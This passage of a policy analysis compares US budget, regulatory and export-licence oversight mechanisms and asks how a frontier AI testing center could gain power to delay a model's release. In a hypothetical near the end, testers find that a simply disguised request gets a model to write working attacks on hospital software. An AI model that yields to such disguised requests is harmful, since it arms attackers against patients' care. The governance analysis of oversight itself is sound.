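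The memo is firmer about how agencies manage research, for example by making grants faster. The head of each agency with at least $3 billion a year for research had 90 days to send Kratsios and Vought an action plan with specific steps, dates and responsible offices. But these plans cover money the agencies already have, not their budget requests.

OSTP benefits from having OMB's signature on the memo, because an agency's budget officer might ignore a letter from the science adviser but will probably read one from the office that is about to judge the agency's request. An agency that doesn't want to change its plans can still describe old programmes in the memo's language. For instance, a materials laboratory that already uses machine learning can present its work as an AI project.

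A late memo is even easier to ignore. The R&D priorities memo usually comes out in August, while agencies are preparing their budget requests, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (FABBS, 2025), an article from a federation of behavioural science societies. But Vought and Kratsios did not send *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2025) until September 23, around when requests are normally due at OMB.

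There is little sign that spending follows the memo. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, wrote that the fiscal 2027 memo would not directly influence federal spending. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing topped the memo's list, but the administration had already favoured both. The administration's earlier budget request, for fiscal 2026, would have cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half while protecting its AI and quantum research. The memo therefore seems to record the president's preferences more than it shapes them.

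It would also do little for frontier AI safety even if agencies followed it closely. The AI priorities for fiscal 2028 are mostly about using AI in science, and none of the nine priorities is about testing frontier models.

Congress could strengthen OSTP by letting it review agencies' science budgets before OMB sees them, and even move money between priorities. The Congressional Research Service warned that agencies might respond by not identifying programmes as science.

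### Certifying drug budgets

The Office of National Drug Control Policy has had a stronger power since 1988, called budget certification. Dozens of agencies spend money on drug control, from the Coast Guard to the Bureau of Prisons, and the office's director reviews what they ask for. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* sets out the procedure:

1. By July 1, the director tells agencies which drug programmes their budgets should fund.
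2. Each agency sends the director its draft drug budget when it sends the draft to its own superiors, before OMB sees it.
3. If the draft is inadequate to carry out the national drug strategy, the director writes down the programmes and sums that would make it adequate.
4. The agency head must include those sums in the request to OMB, with a statement of how the change affects the agency's other work.
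5. The director checks the request and tells Congress whether it is certified or "decertified", which means that it doesn't include enough money.

The law binds the agency, but OMB, the president and Congress can all still cut the figure.

GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) describes one round of certification, for the fiscal 1999 budget. The drug office, then led by the retired general Barry McCaffrey, certified 13 of the 14 budgets it ruled on and decertified the Pentagon's, which had $809 million for drug control. McCaffrey wanted another $141 million, more than half of it to reduce coca production in the Andes. The defence secretary called the sums excessive and said the Pentagon needed new legal authority for some of the work. McCaffrey wrote to members of Congress and appealed to OMB.

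The president's final request for the Pentagon was $883 million, which included about half the increase McCaffrey had sought, and Congress raised it to $937 million. This is the best evidence that certification works, but the Pentagon had said in September that it might add money anyway when it finished its overall budget. Congress was also generous with drug money in general. It gave the Customs Service an extra $267 million, even though McCaffrey's office had certified a request much smaller than the final amount.

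The threat of decertification had a more mixed effect on the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. The health department added about $192 million to the agency's budget after the drug office drafted a letter rejecting it. OMB kept extra money for treatment in the budget but cut so much elsewhere that the president requested $78 million less for the agency's drug work than the department had originally proposed in the autumn. For three of the four agencies GAO studied closely, certification did not raise the president's request.

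By 2011, the office had decertified only one budget, the Pentagon's, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011). The office's officials said the power gave them valuable leverage in negotiations, and the health department's change of mind supports them. But the office may also have rejected so few budgets because it was too easy to satisfy. In 1997 it certified three agencies that had not yet formally submitted complete drug budgets.

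An agency can get around certification by requesting the required sum and letting OMB cut it. If a programme has several purposes, the agency also estimates how much of its cost counts as drug control, which leaves room to manipulate the figure. Agencies can also use late guidance as an excuse. Three of the six that GAO questioned in 2011 said the drug office's guidance had arrived after they had finished their internal budgets.

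The office also lacked the capacity to use its power fully. GAO's *Drug Control*, a 1993 audit, found the three levels of review in the original law impractical, partly because the office had too few staff. *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021) reports that the office issued no strategy in 2017 or 2018, although the director is supposed to judge budgets against the strategy.

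An AI adviser with this power could tell the Treasury that its fiscal 2028 request was inadequate if it left out money for the clearinghouse on AI-related software vulnerabilities. But the adviser would first need a strategy that sets out what each agency must do and roughly what it will cost. The 2025 Action Plan assigns the work but doesn't estimate its cost.

### The National Cyber Director's review

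Congress gave the National Cyber Director a weaker power in 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises agency heads whether the proposals are consistent with national cyber strategy. The director cannot decertify a budget, and the law does not change the agency heads' authority. An agency head who disagrees can send the budget to OMB as it is.

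The national cyber director has more influence when OMB helps. The White House's *FY26 Cybersecurity Priorities Memo* (2024) said the two offices would review agencies' requests together and OMB would give agencies the feedback. Harry Coker, who was about to leave the director's post, still wanted more, saying that agencies needed "budget direction" as well as guidance (Matishak, 2025, *‘We have to prioritize cybersecurity’ within federal budgets, outgoing cyber czar says*).

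In *5 Urgent Tasks for the New National Cyber Director* (2025), published by the Washington think tank FDD, two people who had campaigned for the office's creation also admitted that it had not met expectations, especially in making federal cyber policy coherent. Two months later, the commission that had proposed the office made stronger powers for the director its top recommendation in a report published by FDD (2025). As Johnson summarised the problem, the office can review budgets but can't align cyber spending across departments.

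The AI hacking scare of 2026 tested the office in the field it was created for. Lawfare doubted that the office was driving the administration's response to Mythos, which fits with the leading roles Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent played.

A right to decertify budgets might not have changed much, since OMB would still have had the last word before the president. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy suggested that OMB's chief information security officer should also report to the cyber director. That could be more useful than a formal power to object, because the director would have someone inside the office that makes the important budget decisions.

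### Signing off on regulations

OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has a few dozen staff and can delay a Cabinet department's regulations. Bill Clinton's 1993 order requires agencies to send OIRA a draft of any significant regulation before proposing it and again before making it final. OIRA asks other agencies and White House offices for comments. It normally has up to 90 days to review a draft, and can return it to the agency with written reasons. If the agency and OIRA can't agree, the president can decide. In 2025 Donald Trump extended the review to independent regulators.

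The order names the president's science adviser as one of the people to consult, so OSTP can raise technical objections before a regulation takes effect. But OSTP cannot veto the regulation, a power that belongs to OIRA and ultimately to the president.

Returns, like decertifications, are usually rare. OIRA sent back more drafts in John Graham's first year as George W. Bush's regulatory chief than in Clinton's eight years as president. The law had barely changed, so the difference came mostly from who held the power and what the president wanted. Agencies also write their drafts with the review in mind, and the ideas they drop are hard to count.

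Experts can also lose at this stage. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a stricter limit on ozone, within the range its outside scientific advisers had recommended. Barack Obama asked it to withdraw the rule, citing the burden on a weak economy, and OIRA returned the draft. The agency did not tighten the limit until 2015.

An agency can avoid the review if, instead of a regulation, it uses guidance, a voluntary agreement or a letter to one company, such as the one Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic. The government has also written few rules for frontier developers, so a safety adviser has little to review.

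Sign-off power lets an adviser stop or change a proposal, but not start one. In AI, where most safety measures are voluntary, it would mainly help people who oppose new rules. A safety adviser would gain more from sign-off over the government's own risky uses of AI, because agencies would then need the adviser's permission to act.

### Voting on export licences

Companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and several departments have a say in whether they get one. An order that Clinton signed in 1995 lays out the procedure for most disputed applications:

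1. The Commerce Department has nine days to send an application to the State, Defense and Energy Departments.
2. They have 30 days to recommend approving or denying it. If a department doesn't answer, the procedure assumes it has no objection.
3. If they disagree, a Commerce official who chairs a committee of the four departments decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days.
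5. The losing side has another five days to appeal to a board of Cabinet secretaries, which also votes within 11 days.
6. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the president.

The whole process can take 90 days. Unlike a drug adviser, whose figures OMB can cut, a department here can block an export if it persuades enough of the others. An Energy Department engineer who thinks a chip shipment is dangerous can therefore start a process that may reach the president.

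But engineers don't have votes of their own. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, so the engineer has to persuade a superior who may prefer to save the department's influence for another case. Officials settle the great majority of applications without an appeal, which could mean that they usually agree or that objecting is rarely worth the trouble.

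CAISI and OSTP have no votes, though CAISI can advise the Commerce Department. Giving CAISI a vote would help most when a decision depends on what a customer could do with a chip or model, and less when the main issue is how China might respond.

The simplest way for Commerce to avoid a vote is to change the rules so that an export no longer needs a licence. The president can also settle the policy first, as Trump did in December 2025 when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Officials then had to work out the details.

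The other departments vote on licence applications, but not on new restrictions such as those Lutnick placed on Anthropic's models. They would have had a vote only if someone had then applied for a licence.

### A budget or a department

An adviser with money, like Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, can act without waiting for another agency. The US drug office both reviews other agencies' budgets and runs grant programmes for police task forces and community groups.

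The grants give the office allies outside Washington and something to offer agencies that cooperate, but they have not protected its advisory side. By fiscal 2018, its operating budget, which excludes the grants, had fallen every year since 2010, to $18.4 million, and its staff had shrunk to 65, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three of the six agencies that GAO questioned in 2011 also found it challenging to deal with an office that both oversaw policy and managed programmes.

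Putting the adviser in charge of a department goes further. Jay Clayton, for example, coordinates AI policy while running the intelligence agencies. The adviser gains staff, information and the right to give orders, but only inside that department. Other agencies may share information more slowly with an adviser who now competes with them for money and the president's attention.

By contrast, Congress barred the director of the drug office from holding any other federal post. This leaves the director time for the job but no department's powers to use. For AI, a full-time adviser with a small budget for testing would probably be better than a Cabinet official who can spare an hour a day, though the adviser would still need someone else to act on the results.

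### The case for keeping advice apart from power

Advisers who gain power also attract lobbying. If a tester's signature could delay a product worth billions of dollars, the developer would have a strong reason to try to influence the tester. OIRA meets outsiders about regulations under review often enough that Clinton's 1993 order requires it to disclose those meetings.

Companies lobby people without formal power too, including former advisers who can still call the president. When an official has formal power, outsiders at least know whom to watch, and the law granting that power can require the official to disclose meetings and sell conflicting investments. These requirements would help only if the administration didn't waive them, and it has already waived conflict-of-interest rules for David Sacks.

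Power can also turn an adviser into a rival of the agencies whose help the adviser needs. By 1999 the drug office had never used its right to move money between agencies, which required their consent. It had also never issued a "funds control notice", an order specifying how an agency must spend money it already has. Officials told GAO that they preferred negotiation and that transferring money could damage their relationships.

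They also said that being able to issue such notices made their requests more persuasive. If so, an adviser can benefit from a power without using it, though it's hard to know how much, because officials have an interest in saying their unused powers matter. The Pentagon dispute suggests that an adviser can use a strong power once without permanently losing an agency's cooperation, since the Pentagon still agreed to most of the projects.

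A more serious worry is that politics will distort the findings. An official who dislikes an advisory report can ignore it, but if the report automatically blocks a release, the official has a reason to change it or replace whoever writes it. Testers may also soften their own findings if a single sentence could block a product launch.

Keeping CAISI weak does not protect its findings, though. Officials stopped it from publishing on frontier models when it had no power to block anything. A fixed term for its director and a legal right to publish would protect its findings better. Congress could also have a different official decide how to respond to a finding, so that CAISI's job would still be to report what a model can do.

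The best argument for separating expert advice from decision-making power is democratic accountability. A tester can establish that a model writes working attack code in four attempts out of ten. But hospitals could use the same model to find their own security flaws, so whether to delay it is partly a question of values, which the tester has no special authority to answer. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision, but most won't know who directs a testing center.

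The officials who decide such things from day to day are all unelected, including the commerce secretary. Democratic control depends on whether someone accountable can overrule the expert in time. Budget certification and export licensing both allow this, because the president can make the final decision. If an accountable official signs whatever the expert writes, the safeguard is only formal, as Aghion and Tirole's theory would suggest. It therefore makes sense to let experts determine facts and impose short delays, and to have an accountable official decide on anything longer.

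### A serious flaw before release

Suppose a developer gives CAISSI a model 30 days before its planned release. On day 12, the testers find that a simply disguised request gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software. The developer says it can fix the safeguards in three weeks, three days more than it has. But it thinks the flaw is minor and wants to keep its release date.

| Design | What it could do in the remaining 18 days |
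|---|---|
| OSTP and OMB's priorities memo | Nothing; a memo in summer 2027 would be about money for the year starting October 2028 |
| Drug-style budget certification | Nothing now, though it might earlier have got the center enough testers to find the flaw sooner |
| The National Cyber Director's budget review | Nothing now, and only advice on earlier budgets |
| Regulatory review | Nothing, unless the government tried to write an emergency rule, which the review could slow down |
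| A vote on export licences | Hold up foreign access, if the model needed a licence |
| Power to delay a release | Hold the model back while the developer fixes it |

Only the last two could affect this release. A vote on a licence would not cover domestic users, unless the company had to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The vote might also have no effect if officials approved the licence quickly or the model did not need one.

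A short power of delay would fit the problem better. CAISSI's director could hold the release for up to 14 days after the planned date, and would have to give the developer the evidence at once. The commerce secretary could lift the hold at any time or extend it once, with written reasons. In this case the developer would need only three of the 14 days to fix the problem, and the testers perhaps a few more to check the fix.

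The law would also have to say what happens if the secretary does nothing. Under existing procedures, silence mostly lets the action go ahead. An agency's request to move drug-control money counts as approved if the drug office doesn't answer within 30 days, and a department that doesn't respond about an export licence is treated as having no objection. Letting the hold expire after 14 days would follow that practice and prevent the secretary's inaction from giving the testers an indefinite veto.

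The center would also need a rule against false alarms. Before ordering a delay, its testers should try the same task on models that are already public, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, holding back one more model would do little good.

Congress would probably have to give a testing center the power to delay a domestic release, because no existing law clearly does so. It would also have to require the most capable developers to submit their models, or the power would apply only to companies that chose to cooperate.
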